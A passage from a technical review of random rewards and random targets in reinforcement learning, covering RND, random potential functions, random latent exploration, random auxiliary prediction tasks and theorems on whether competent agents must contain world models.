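With ten noisy dimensions, this is 0.91 if the bandwidth is ten times the noise, but only 0.004 if they are equal, which means the target's outputs for the two observations are almost unrelated. If the predictor also has trouble fitting the noise, a familiar state will keep looking new. A larger bandwidth reduces the effect of noise but may also hide real differences between states. Jeong and colleagues suggest using separate bandwidths for the noisy and relevant parts of an observation, which requires some way of telling them apart.

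### Fading signals and unlucky targets

Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, argue that RND's signal disappears as the predictor adapts. They collected 2,700 states from a successful run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, trained the predictor on the earlier ones and measured its error on later ones. With RND, the error converged towards zero. The random target's outputs differed clearly between rooms but were very similar for states within the same room, so small changes hardly affected the bonus.

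The bonus should fade at states as the agent visits them, but it is a problem if it also fades at states the agent has not reached. In the infinite-width theory, more training on the same data can cause this only up to a point, but collecting new data on every side of an unvisited state can cause more of it, as with the ring. Dividing the bonuses by their standard deviation partly makes up for a general decline, but it can't restore differences between states where the predictor imitates the random network equally well.

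Pecháč and colleagues instead trained the target on the agent's observations, using three methods that encourage it to give different outputs for different states. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average highest score was 6,689 with RND and between 7,212 and 14,973 with the trained targets. On *Venture*, the best trained target was only about as good as RND. On *Pitfall!*, no agent found any reward. The agents with trained targets explored several rooms, but each room contained so many moving objects that the bonus fell very slowly. A trained target is no longer a random objective, because it contains information about the observations. The improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests that a random target can lack sensitivity to the small differences that matter in a particular game.

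Pecháč and colleagues also point out that RND needs well-chosen starting weights for its target. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) agrees that RND is a strong exploration method but finds that small choices in the random target and training procedure can matter a great deal. It proposes using a distribution of random targets instead of one. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution, partly to make the bonuses more consistent.

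Two equally unfamiliar states can get different bonuses by chance, and averaging over many outputs reduces the difference. But averaging doesn't help if the target's architecture, weight scale or normalisation gives it an unsuitable kernel, because every output then has the same defect.

### Do the equations describe real networks?

The theory of Zanger and colleagues assumes that Θ never changes, which rules out feature learning, in which a network's hidden layers change how they represent inputs. It also assumes a fixed dataset and gradient descent in tiny steps on all the data at once. But an exploring agent's actions change its dataset during training, and its networks train on small batches.

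Zanger and colleagues tested part of this gap by comparing the errors of a 512-output RND network to the variance among 512 separately trained networks. The dataset was small, with 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions. The two measures agreed more closely as the networks became wider, and this trend was already visible at practical widths. The experiment supports the mathematics, but it is weak evidence about large networks that process images.

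Jeong and colleagues argue that the approximation can be expected to work for RND in particular, because a random target has no coherent task structure, so the predictor should learn few new features. But in the experiments by Grill and Sarnthein described earlier, networks that copied a random teacher developed better features than the teacher's. In *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, Choi and Chung (2019) found a similar improvement in an RND predictor trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. A linear classifier trained on the outputs of the predictor's fifteenth layer reached 42.1% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for an untrained network, although the untrained features did better with a larger classifier. Predictors' features therefore do change during training, and the equivalence with ensembles is an approximation whose accuracy has to be measured in each case.

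### Blurred photographs and house numbers

If RND's error measures unfamiliarity, it should be higher on images of a kind that the predictor has never trained on. Choi and Chung trained a predictor on CIFAR-10, then compared its errors on random pairs of images, each with one new CIFAR-10 image and one image from another collection. Photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, had the higher error in 94% of pairs. But photographs of house numbers, from SVHN, had the higher error in only 21% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For a predictor trained on TinyImageNet, the figure for house numbers was 8%. By this measure, house numbers were usually more familiar than new images of the kind the predictor had trained on.

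Choi and Chung found the same weakness with blurred images. To blur an image, they treated each colour channel as a matrix, split it into components ordered by strength, and removed the 28 weakest. The blurred CIFAR-10 images had lower errors than the originals throughout training, even though the predictor was trained only on the originals. They think the method failed on house numbers because those images also contain less detail.

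The theory suggests that this can happen because the predictor learns some patterns much more easily than others. An image made mostly of easy patterns can have a low error even if nothing like it appears in the training data, so the error reflects how simple the image is as well as how familiar it is.

Choi and Chung's remedy adds a second random target. The predictor learns to match the first target on the original images and the second on blurred copies. The score for a new image is still its error against the first target, so blurred images now score high because the predictor has learned to match the second target on them. House numbers then had the higher error in 98% of pairs, and the figure for LSUN rose to 98.5%.

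Choi and Chung tuned the strength of the blur in these tests using examples of the unfamiliar images, which would not normally be available. When they instead used three evenly spaced levels of blur, chosen without such examples, the figure for house numbers was still 97%. Either way, the remedy adds information the random target didn't have, because a person had to notice that the detector misclassified blurred images as familiar.

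Another option is to change the inputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies RND to a robot's observations after another network has converted them into shorter lists of numbers, so the similarities that define novelty depend partly on what that network has learned.

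## Does chasing random rewards help an agent explore?

Chasing random rewards often helps an agent explore, even when the rewards carry no information about which states are new. On thirteen Atari games where RND is known to help, one type of random reward produced about three quarters of RND's improvement. But it did much worse than RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game that made RND well known.

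### Does an RND agent seek out novelty?

Burda and colleagues attribute RND's success to novelty. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal questioned whether the bonus measures novelty and whether the agent maximises it.

An agent trained on an open grid about 50 cells wide, with the RND bonus as its only reward. It learned using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that explores by choosing actions partly at random.

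A state's visit count can only go up, so a bonus that measured novelty should never rise. But in the top left corner of the grid, the bonus rose from 0 at episode 10 to about 0.2 at episode 20, the highest on the grid at that point. The bonus also rose in places with a much larger predictor network. Training on recent observations can make a network forget older ones, and this could happen in a larger network too. If forgetting is the cause, the bonus still measures novelty, but only relative to what the agent has seen recently.

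The agent was also poor at collecting the bonus. It earned more than a policy that moved at random at episode 10 (218.77 compared with 41.01), but less by episode 20 (0.62 compared with 21.50). Mahankali and colleagues repeated the comparison with four settings for how random the agent's policy was, and the random policy earned more in 19 of 24 checks.

This is weaker evidence against the novelty explanation than it may seem. The predictor learns whatever the agent sees, so the bonus disappears along the agent's usual route, and the policy takes many updates to find another. A random mover has no usual route and typically drifts about 22 cells along each axis in a 1,000-step episode. The agent collects little bonus because its policy lags behind the bonus, but the agent could still cover the whole grid over the course of training.

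### A random reward that cancels out

To find out whether novelty is necessary, Mahankali and colleagues replaced the bonus with a random reward that ignores the agent's past. A random network Φ assigns a number to each observation, and moving from s to s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ close to 1, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher number and loses reward when it moves to a lower one. The program redraws the last layer of Φ every few rounds of training, which gives the states new numbers. This method is called random potential functions (RPF).

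A reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, its discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same cancellation repeats along the path. The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy receives the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. The proof assumes Φ stays fixed and the run never ends, so it applies only approximately when the program keeps redrawing Φ.

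State values under this reward therefore contain no information about the environment. Without a task reward, the value of each state is −Φ(s) under every policy, wherever the walls are. This means the random reward can only influence an agent that is still learning. Such an agent is rewarded immediately for moving to a state with a higher Φ, and by the time it learns from experience that it will lose the gain later, Φ may have changed.

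### Thirteen Atari games

Mahankali and colleagues tested RPF on thirteen games where earlier results showed a clear advantage for RND over plain PPO. These were the average scores over five runs:

| Game | PPO alone | With RND | With RPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8,426 | 11,231 | 12,043 |
| Berzerk | 1,132 | 1,449 | 1,505 |
| Bowling | 18.0 | 24.2 | 32.2 |
| Frostbite | 1,080 | 1,740 | 2,341 |
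| Ice Hockey | 5.6 | 8.8 | 10.6 |
| Kangaroo | 6,125 | 8,273 | 8,463 |
| Venture | 105 | 1,370 | 1,393 |
| Demon Attack | 5,622 | 9,124 | 6,681 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,496 | 546 |
| Phoenix | 8,134 | 10,906 | 8,059 |
| Road Runner | 46,687 | 59,545 | 36,377 |
| Seaquest | 1,464 | 1,989 | 1,752 |
| Tennis | −0.1 | 4.6 | −0.5 |

RPF beat RND on the first seven games and lost on the other six. Its overall score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs, was 0.73 on a scale where PPO alone scores 0 and RND scores 1.

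Mahankali and colleagues' figures suggest that RND has a small advantage over RPF, although they conclude that RND has no significant chance of beating it. They put the probability that RPF does better on one of these games at 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.46, which excludes an even chance. They also tuned RPF on *Venture*, one of the test games, but took RND's settings from earlier work. RPF and RND were about equal on eight other games, where PPO alone does better than RND.

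RPF's overall score fell to 0.37 when the program never redrew Φ. It was 0.40 when the program redrew Φ but used Φ(s′) alone as the reward, perhaps because that reward doesn't cancel out and can draw the agent away from the game. Giving RND's bonus the same cancelling form as RPF's reward lowered RND's score from 1 to 0.65, so the form alone can't explain RPF's success.

RPF's learning was unstable on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Mahankali and colleagues suspect this is because its reward never fades. An agent whose reward keeps changing may forget how to return to promising places, whereas RND's bonus changes smoothly and tends to shrink.

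### Telling the agent which reward it is chasing

An RPF agent isn't told what Φ currently is. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also by Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, with two colleagues, introduces a method called RLE that gives the policy and value networks the random vector z that defines the current random reward. Another network, φ, converts each new observation s into a vector, and the agent receives the reward φ(s)·z, which is high when φ(s) points in roughly the same direction as z. The policy and value networks train on the task reward plus a small multiple of this random reward. RLE draws a new z for each trajectory, or sooner if the trajectory is long. On Atari, it keeps each z for at most 1,280 steps.

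Seeing z matters because z and −z are equally likely, so the random reward for any state averages to zero over many draws. A policy that can't see z therefore has no lasting reason to prefer one state to another, while one that can see z can learn to go one way for z and the opposite way for −z. Hiding z from both networks reduced performance on *Venture*.

The first test of RLE used a 50-by-50 grid divided into four rooms, with openings one cell wide. The agent started in the top right corner and had no task. After 2.5 million steps, the PPO agent had stayed mostly in the starting room, while the RLE agent had spread across all four. RND also reached the other rooms, as did NoisyNet, which adds random noise to a network's weights.

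With a reward of 1 in the opposite corner, RLE and NoisyNet both averaged 0.6 over five runs, while RND and PPO averaged 0. RLE therefore wasn't the only form of randomness that worked. In another test, a small patch of the grid gave random observations, like the noisy television described earlier. The RLE agent found the patch and kept exploring elsewhere.

*Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests RLE on the standard set of 57 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. RLE had a higher average score than PPO on about 40 games, and a higher average score than RND on about 40. RND did worse than PPO on most games, so it suits a narrower range of them. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RLE scored 79, compared with 4,407 for RND and 2,077 for PPO alone.

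The researchers also tested RLE on nine simulated robot tasks from Isaac Gym, with five runs per task. RLE was significantly more likely than not to beat both PPO and RND on a given task, although its overall score was about the same as RND's. Its largest gains over PPO were in two tasks where a robot hand must turn an object to a target position.

### What should the reward depend on?

Random rewards redrawn at every step favour no route over another, like the coin tosses in the opening maze. Agents trained with them scored −0.15 overall on Mahankali and colleagues' thirteen games, slightly worse than PPO alone, and did much worse than RLE on the robot tasks.

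In a more recent test with a different result, *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) added independent Gaussian noise to every reward and gradually reduced it to zero during training. This method improved both PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains repeatedly on stored experience, on nine simulated control tasks. In one robot-hand task with a rare reward, SAC scored 0.3 alone and 68.3 with the noise, compared with 69.7 for RND. The noisy agents usually learned more slowly than RND but often reached similar final scores.

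The noise averages to zero over many steps, but not over the limited number that a network trains on at once, so each update also pushes the value estimates in a random direction. Because the network generalises, the push affects similar states together, and the agent may temporarily prefer one region to another for no good reason. Ma and colleagues prove that one such update makes the network's outputs more varied without changing their expected average. They argue that more varied outputs lead to more varied trajectories, but this doesn't always follow, since an agent can vary its actions a lot while staying in one room.

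Two details may explain the conflict with the earlier tests. Ma and colleagues fade out the noise, while the other experiments apparently kept it at full strength. Their version of SAC also stores each noise value with the step that received it. Repeated training then treats the noise as a lasting reward for that experience, so the noise comes to depend on what the agent observed. Ma and colleagues expect their method to struggle when rewards are extremely rare or require very long sequences of actions.

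A reward that depends on the observation can still respond to the wrong features. On Atari, only the last layer of RLE's φ is random and frozen, while its convolutional layers slowly follow those of the value network. With all of φ random, RLE was slightly less likely to beat PPO on a given game, though its overall score hardly changed. The drop is probably because the value network learns to respond to things that affect the score, whereas a random network may respond most to whatever changes the most pixels. The convolutional layers that follow the value network contain information about the game, so the reward isn't strictly a random objective, but most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on that information.

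### Random goals and random movements

Robotics researchers had already compared random goals with random actions. In "goal babbling", a robot picks an outcome at random and tries to produce it, while in "motor babbling" it makes random movements and records what happens. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* that choosing a goal is equivalent to choosing a reward function, so a robot that babbles goals is also pursuing random rewards.

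Random movements tend to produce the same few outcomes. Suppose a robot arm on a flat surface has 15 equal segments and joints that turn freely. If all the joint angles are random, the segments point in different directions and largely cancel out. About 63% of postures then put the hand within the central 7% of the area it can reach, and fewer than one in 1,000 put it in the outer half of that area. If the robot instead picks random points within reach as its goals, half of them are in the outer half.

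Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, describe the problem as learning ten ways to push a ball forward instead of how to push it in ten directions. Their simulated arm uses its past movements to estimate how to reach a goal, and tries small random movements when the estimate fails. A failed attempt can still be useful because, as Forestier and colleagues note, a robot that tries to push an object right but pushes it left has learned how to push it left.

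Baranes and Oudeyer tested each method by asking the arm to reach 100 new positions. With 15 joints and goals mostly within reach, random goals led to clearly smaller errors than random movements. They also did better with 15 and 30 joints when the area for choosing goals was more than nine times the area the arm could reach. With seven joints, however, random movements gave smaller errors from about 25,000 movements until random goals caught up near the end, at 200,000. The arm had spent much of its time attempting unreachable goals, and with fewer joints there was less repetition for random goals to avoid.

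In another experiment, a four-legged robot had 24 adjustable settings for its gait. Compared with random movements, 10,000 trials with random goals only slightly widened the range of positions the robot reached, but made it significantly better at reaching new targets. Choosing goals where the robot's ability was changing fastest worked better still, covering almost twice the distance forwards and backwards and up to three times the distance sideways.

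The choice of possible goals matters too. According to *Autonomous discovery of the goal space to learn a parameterized skill* (2018), a robot that picked its goals from all possible camera images would spend most of its time trying to produce patterns of random pixels. RLE avoids this because φ(s)·z scores whatever the agent observes. If the highest scores are out of reach, the agent can still pursue the best ones it can reach until the program draws a new z.

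Goals can also narrow a robot's experience. In *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020), a robot learned what it could do with its surroundings. It discovered far fewer possibilities when it pursued goals whenever it could, probably because it could set goals only for kinds of effect it already knew. When it acted randomly, it found new possibilities quickly but took longer to master them.

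### Novelty or variety?

The Atari results show that an agent can get much of RND's benefit without measuring novelty, but novelty may still play a part in RND. RND, RPF and RLE all change the agent's objective over time, but only RND does so based on where the agent has been. Its bonus falls in places the agent has visited, which makes other places relatively more attractive.

How much this matters depends on the layout of the environment. Suppose a game has 24 equally accessible rooms, and each random reward sends the agent to one of them. The agent needs about 91 rewards on average to visit every room, compared with 24 if it could remember which rooms it had seen. The simplicity of the method may justify the extra rewards. But if a room lies behind ten choices in a row, and a random reward favours the right option at each with probability 1/2, only about one reward in 1,000 leads there.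 A novelty bonus can instead draw the agent to the edge of the area it knows and then slightly beyond it.

The scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* fit this account, since the game requires long sequences of correct actions and both random-reward methods did far worse than RND. But the methods also differ in whether the extra reward fades, so the scores don't prove it.

In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues combine the two ideas by rewarding an agent for errors in predicting the long-run totals of random rewards. The random rewards give the agent varied quantities to predict, and the bonus shrinks as its predictions improve. They designed the method partly for environments where the agent sees only part of the state, because ordinary novelty bonuses can disappear too early there.

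## Do random prediction tasks teach an agent about its world?

Random prediction tasks can teach a network features good enough to play video games, though the benefit varies widely between experiments. In these tasks the agent predicts how a random quantity will change instead of pursuing a random reward, and learning to predict well changes how its network represents the world.

The early layers of a game-playing network turn each observation into a list of numbers, called features, and the last few layers turn those features into actions and value estimates. When a game rarely gives rewards, the early layers have little to learn from. An auxiliary task gives them more by adding another set of final layers that predict something else from the same features. Training then also adjusts the early layers to reduce the errors in those predictions.

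### Random questions about the future

Designers usually choose auxiliary tasks by hand. One task is to predict future reward under ten different discount factors. In pixel control, the agent learns how much it could change each part of the screen. CURL trains the network to match different random crops of the same frames.

Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, generated the tasks at random instead. For Atari games, they did this as follows:

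1. They divided each frame into 16 patches and applied the same random weighted sum to the pixels of every patch. A patch's random feature is the size of the change in this sum from one frame to the next.
2. The first 16 predictions are the discounted future totals of these features under the agent's current policy.
3. Eight further layers of predictions each assume that the agent takes a particular action next. The target is a randomly chosen feature plus a randomly chosen prediction from the layer below, both measured one step later.

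A prediction from the third layer might therefore be how much certain patches will change if the agent moves left, fires and then moves right. For a game with four actions, the network makes 528 predictions in all. It is trained by temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with what the agent observes one step later plus the network's prediction from that point.

A small example shows why the actions matter. An agent moves at random around an empty 7-by-7 room, and the network has to estimate each cell's value when the goal is in the top row. Zheng and colleagues first trained the features to predict the discounted total of a hand-picked quantity, whether a wall had just blocked the agent's move. This worked badly because cells on opposite sides of the room have the same total even if only one of them is near the goal.

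Predictions about particular moves worked much better. A single move separates the corners, the cells along each wall and the middle of the room. Three moves are enough to tell every cell apart, and the error fell to zero at that depth. In the first three columns, a wall blocks the first, second or third step to the left, and in the last three the same happens on the right. Only the middle column allows three steps either way. When the team replaced wall contact with random features, a single feature did worse than wall contact, but 64 eventually did as well.

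Zheng and colleagues then added random predictions to A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together. They tested it on 49 Atari games and on 12 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. The random predictions matched or clearly beat each of the hand-designed tasks. CURL, which they tried only on Atari, lowered scores in the long run.

In a harder test, the game's rewards could not adjust the early layers, so the features came only from the auxiliary task. On Atari, agents with features from random predictions still scored higher than ordinary A2C, which uses rewards to train the whole network, but agents with features from the hand-designed tasks did not. On DeepMind Lab, agents with features from random predictions matched ordinary A2C by the end of training.

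The features in this test were not fully independent of the rewards, because the policy that collected the observations was still learning from those rewards. The Atari comparison also had no agent with untrained early layers, so it doesn't isolate what the network's architecture contributed. But on six of the games, Zheng and colleagues kept the architecture of the early layers fixed and changed only the prediction questions. Predicting one step ahead did worst in every game, and leaving out the actions consistently lowered scores. Predicting only the discounted totals of many random features came closer to the full method, which did better on three games, roughly tied on two and did worse on one.

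### What many random rewards do to the features

Discounted totals are the easiest of these predictions to analyse, because they are the values of random rewards. Slow patterns, such as a contrast between two rooms, dominate those values. Tang and Munos asked whether a network that learns the values also learns these patterns as features.

The predicted values are the product Φw, where Φ has a row of features for each state and w has a column of weights for each reward. With one reward and one feature, the feature can equal the value for that reward, which fits perfectly but may be useless for any other reward. With many rewards and only a few features, the features have to capture what the values for different rewards have in common.

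Tang and Munos's theorem has three main assumptions. The transition matrix P is symmetric, the weights w are always the best ones for the current features, and the rewards satisfy RRᵀ = I, where R has a column for each reward. Independent random rewards come closer to meeting this last condition, after scaling, as their number grows. Under these assumptions, training never lowers

f(Φ) = Tr(Φᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹Φ)

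and raises it for as long as the features keep changing. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the matrix in the middle is the successor representation. If the features start out with length 1 and at right angles to each other, they stay that way. Under that restriction, f is highest when the features span the leading eigenvectors of P.

In the earlier example with four states in two rooms, f is 10 + 5.26 = 15.26 for two features that capture the overall level and the contrast between rooms, but only 2 for two features that capture just the contrasts within rooms. Those within-room contrasts are also eigenvectors, so training that started exactly there would stay there. The theorem therefore shows that training moves towards the leading patterns, but doesn't guarantee that it reaches them.

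To see what happens without symmetry, Tang and Munos simulated 100 random environments with 30 states each, using two features. They scaled f so that its maximum in a symmetric environment would be 1. During training, f generally rose, though not steadily, and it rose faster and further as they increased the number of rewards from one to eight. They counted values of f above 0.8 as good and judged that four to eight rewards were enough to produce good features.

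The benefit was much smaller on Atari. Tang and Munos used the DQN algorithm on 15 games, with the outputs of random networks as extra rewards, and trained separate final layers to predict the values of these rewards. They tried between 4 and 256 random rewards and settled on 16. Over three runs, this agent did only marginally better than a DQN whose learning rate they had also tuned.

One reason for the gap is the second assumption, which requires the final layers to adapt much faster than the features. When Tang and Munos raised the final layers' learning rate to imitate this, performance usually got worse, because the final layers removed most of the error and left less for the features to learn from.

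The other assumptions also fit Atari poorly. Many moves in a game are hard to undo, so the transitions aren't symmetric. A random network tends to give similar rewards to similar frames, so the rewards aren't independent. Improving the agent's policy also changes P and its leading patterns.

The choice of games probably mattered as well. DQN was already known to do reasonably well on these 15, so the ordinary rewards may have taught it most of the features it needed. *Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies found random rewards especially useful as auxiliary tasks when a game's own rewards are rare. The marginal gain is therefore weak evidence about how much the random predictions teach, and better evidence that the agent needed little extra teaching.

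### Practising before the task is known

Random rewards could be more useful before an agent has a task. Farebrother and colleagues trained features on stored Atari play without using the games' rewards. For each training task, they used a random network to select a set of frames, which earn a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The network being trained predicts the long-run total of this reward for a player who presses buttons at random.

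Each task rewards a set of frames because an exact frame seldom recurs, so a reward for a single frame would almost always be 0. The tasks use a random player so that they depend on the game and not on the agent's current behaviour. In theory, the best features for such tasks span the leading singular vectors of the successor measure, which extends the successor representation from single states to sets of states.

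Farebrother and colleagues then trained a linear value function on top of the features, using about four million interactions that included the game's rewards. It performed comparably to DQN on a number of games, though DQN needs many times more interactions with rewards.

More tasks did not always produce better features. The smallest networks did best with ten or fewer tasks, and the largest with 50 to 100. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that a single random task may teach a network much more than the theory implies, since the theory mostly assumes unlimited capacity.

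With these features, the agent must still learn a value function for the new task. In *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) instead train networks to make predictions that an agent can recombine. They draw K random networks φ₁, …, φ_K, each of which assigns a number to every state-action pair. They then train a second set of networks on stored experience without rewards. Each network Q_k in this set learns to predict the total of φ_k's outputs that follows from a given state and sequence of actions.

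When a new task arrives, the method fits its reward as a weighted sum of the random functions, using ordinary linear regression:

r(s, a) ≈ w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_Kφ_K(s, a)

The same weights then give the total reward for any sequence of actions:

Q(s, a₁, …, a_H) ≈ w₁Q₁(s, a₁, …, a_H) + … + w_KQ_K(s, a₁, …, a_H)

For example, if the new reward is twice the first random function minus the second, the total is 2Q₁ − Q₂. The agent can compare many sequences this way, carry out the start of the best one and then plan again.

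The Q_k contain information about the transitions but never predict an individual future state. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage over a model that predicts one step at a time, which takes its own predictions as inputs and so accumulates errors. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a run of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. Their method worked on various simulated tasks in which robots handle objects or move around. It needs enough random functions to approximate the new reward, and any error in that approximation carries over into the plan.

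Optimal values don't add up in this way, because each reward has its own best policy. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by training an agent on many random rewards and giving it a description of the current one. An encoder network produces the description from a sample of states and their rewards. For a new task, a person only needs to supply a few states labelled with rewards, and the agent can attempt the task without further training. In simulated robot tasks, this method often did better than earlier ones.

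### Are purely random rewards enough?

The successful methods use random quantities within a framework that people designed. Zheng and colleagues chose to predict changes in patches of the screen and to make the predictions depend on actions. They didn't compare different ways of generating the random questions, so it isn't clear how much the choices other than depth and actions matter.

Farebrother and colleagues point out that rewards of 0 and 1 resemble those in many Atari games, and that one can adjust how often they occur to match a game's true reward. A random reward adjusted this way contains some information about the true reward, but only roughly how common it is.

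A network with few features can also lose details that a later task requires. Suppose a task in the two-room example gives a reward only in A1. The values of A1 and A2 are then 4.32 and 3.32, but features that capture only the leading two patterns give both states a value of 3.82. An agent using these features could find the right room but could not tell which of the two states to choose. More random rewards would not help, because the network already has the best two features for random rewards in general. The network would need either more features or tasks that put more weight on the missing detail.

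### Does competence at many goals require a world model?

The work on pretraining is about what an agent learns from random tasks. A related question is what an agent must have learned if it is already good at many tasks. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model. Richens and colleagues dispute this for agents that can pursue a wide range of goals.

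The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for predictive models, video generators, learned simulators and other systems, and that a world model need not cover every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues, however, require a world model to approximate all the transition probabilities to within a known error.

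Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The proof shows how to infer a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and someone gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press button A, and then the door must open at most r times in the next ten pushes, or it can press button B, and then the door must open more than r times. If r is 2, B has a 62% chance of success, so a perfect agent presses B. If r is 3, A has a 65% chance, so it presses A. The switch at r = 3 suggests that the door opens on about three pushes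 in ten.

For a transition with probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.007 for n = 10,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound for n = 101 rises to 0.10. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For p = 0.001 and n = 101, the bound is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent could be competent in this sense and have learned almost nothing about rare events.

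Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the state. The proof requires this limit on δ because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would always reach at least half the best success rate, and its choices would contain no information about the door.

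Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. An observer could ask the agent to choose between the door opening on one try and staying shut for several tries in a row. If the door opens on 30% of tries, one opening is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). The agent's choices in these two cases place the door's chance of opening between 27.6% and 31.8%.

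The extension to partly hidden states shows more clearly how much the competence assumption contributes. Suppose all states look the same to the agent. After pressing the first button, it can wander at random until it has pushed the door enough times, which is still optimal because the goals have no time limit. Its only real decision is which button to press, and for that it needs one probability and some arithmetic. It could achieve the goal without being able to tell that it had.

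Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to an agent's observations instead of the true states, an agent that sees nothing would not need to know the transitions. Penalising delay might also make the result false. The goals in the proofs test knowledge of transition probabilities almost directly, so it is less surprising that an agent that does well on them must have that knowledge. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be sufficient. It is unclear how far this extends to everyday tasks, where success rarely depends on knowing exact probabilities.

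Random goals would seldom take this either-or form, but random rewards can also reveal the transition probabilities if the agent predicts values instead of choosing actions. If the rewards are known, exact values for as many Gaussian rewards as there are states determine every transition probability under the policy. The networks described above make approximate predictions for far fewer rewards than there are states, so this argument doesn't show that they contain a complete model.

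Even a complete set of transition probabilities doesn't determine everything about the world. If two parts of the state always change together, for example, the probabilities may not be enough to tell which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can therefore perform perfectly on every goal in its environment without knowing which one does, although it may need that knowledge if the environment changes. They also stress that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

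### What must an agent remember?

An older argument for internal models has the same difficulty. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the system it controls. They measured success by low entropy, so a regulator could succeed by making outcomes predictable, even if those outcomes were undesirable.

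They proved only that the best regulator without needless randomness takes a definite action in each state of the system, which is much weaker than the title. Richens and colleagues point out that a regulator that always does the same thing meets that description. A regulator that copies its input also meets it. The post *a generalization of the good regulator theorem* adds that results of this kind describe an agent's behaviour and establish nothing about its internal structure.

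In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), John Wentworth looks for conditions under which the regulator has to store a model. The regulator receives some information about the system, keeps part of it in memory, and later receives more information that determines which decision it faces. Wentworth makes four assumptions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to carry information from the first stage to the second.
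- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- For any two different beliefs about the system that the first information could justify, at least one possible later decision has a different best answer.

A weather forecast illustrates the last assumption. If someone hears the forecast in the morning and only has to decide later whether to take an umbrella, they only need to remember whether rain was likely enough to bring one. If a friend might offer them a bet on rain at any odds, they need to remember the exact chance of rain.

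Wentworth concludes that the memory must correspond one-to-one with the regulator's best beliefs about the system, meaning the probabilities it would get by Bayesian inference from the first information. If two situations justify different beliefs, some later decision requires the regulator to tell them apart, so the memory must differ. Storing a difference between situations that justify the same beliefs would waste memory, because the best decisions are the same in both.

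Randomly drawn decisions can be varied enough to distinguish between forecasts. Suppose each bet on rain breaks even at a probability of rain drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. Forecasts of 60% and 70% then lead to different choices in one bet out of ten, on average. Among 30 random bets, there is a 96% chance that at least one separates the two forecasts, even if no bet is designed using knowledge of the weather.

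The other assumptions are harder to meet. Trained networks rarely make the best possible decisions, and ordinary training doesn't require them to store as little as possible. A large network might keep many irrelevant details or rely on shortcuts that work for the decisions it has faced. The correspondence also doesn't determine how the memory encodes the beliefs, so a person inspecting the memory might not recognise them.

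Tang and Munos's simulations use only two features, which are too few to predict the values of all random rewards in a 30-state environment. Training therefore tends to keep the patterns that matter most across the rewards, and it can discard the rest even if a later task depends on them.

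## Why do random rewards improve some language models?

Random rewards improve some language models because those models already have abilities or memorised answers that they don't reliably use, and training can by chance make the models use them more often. Researchers disagree about how this happens. The average gains are often much smaller than the best ones.

### Grading answers against each other

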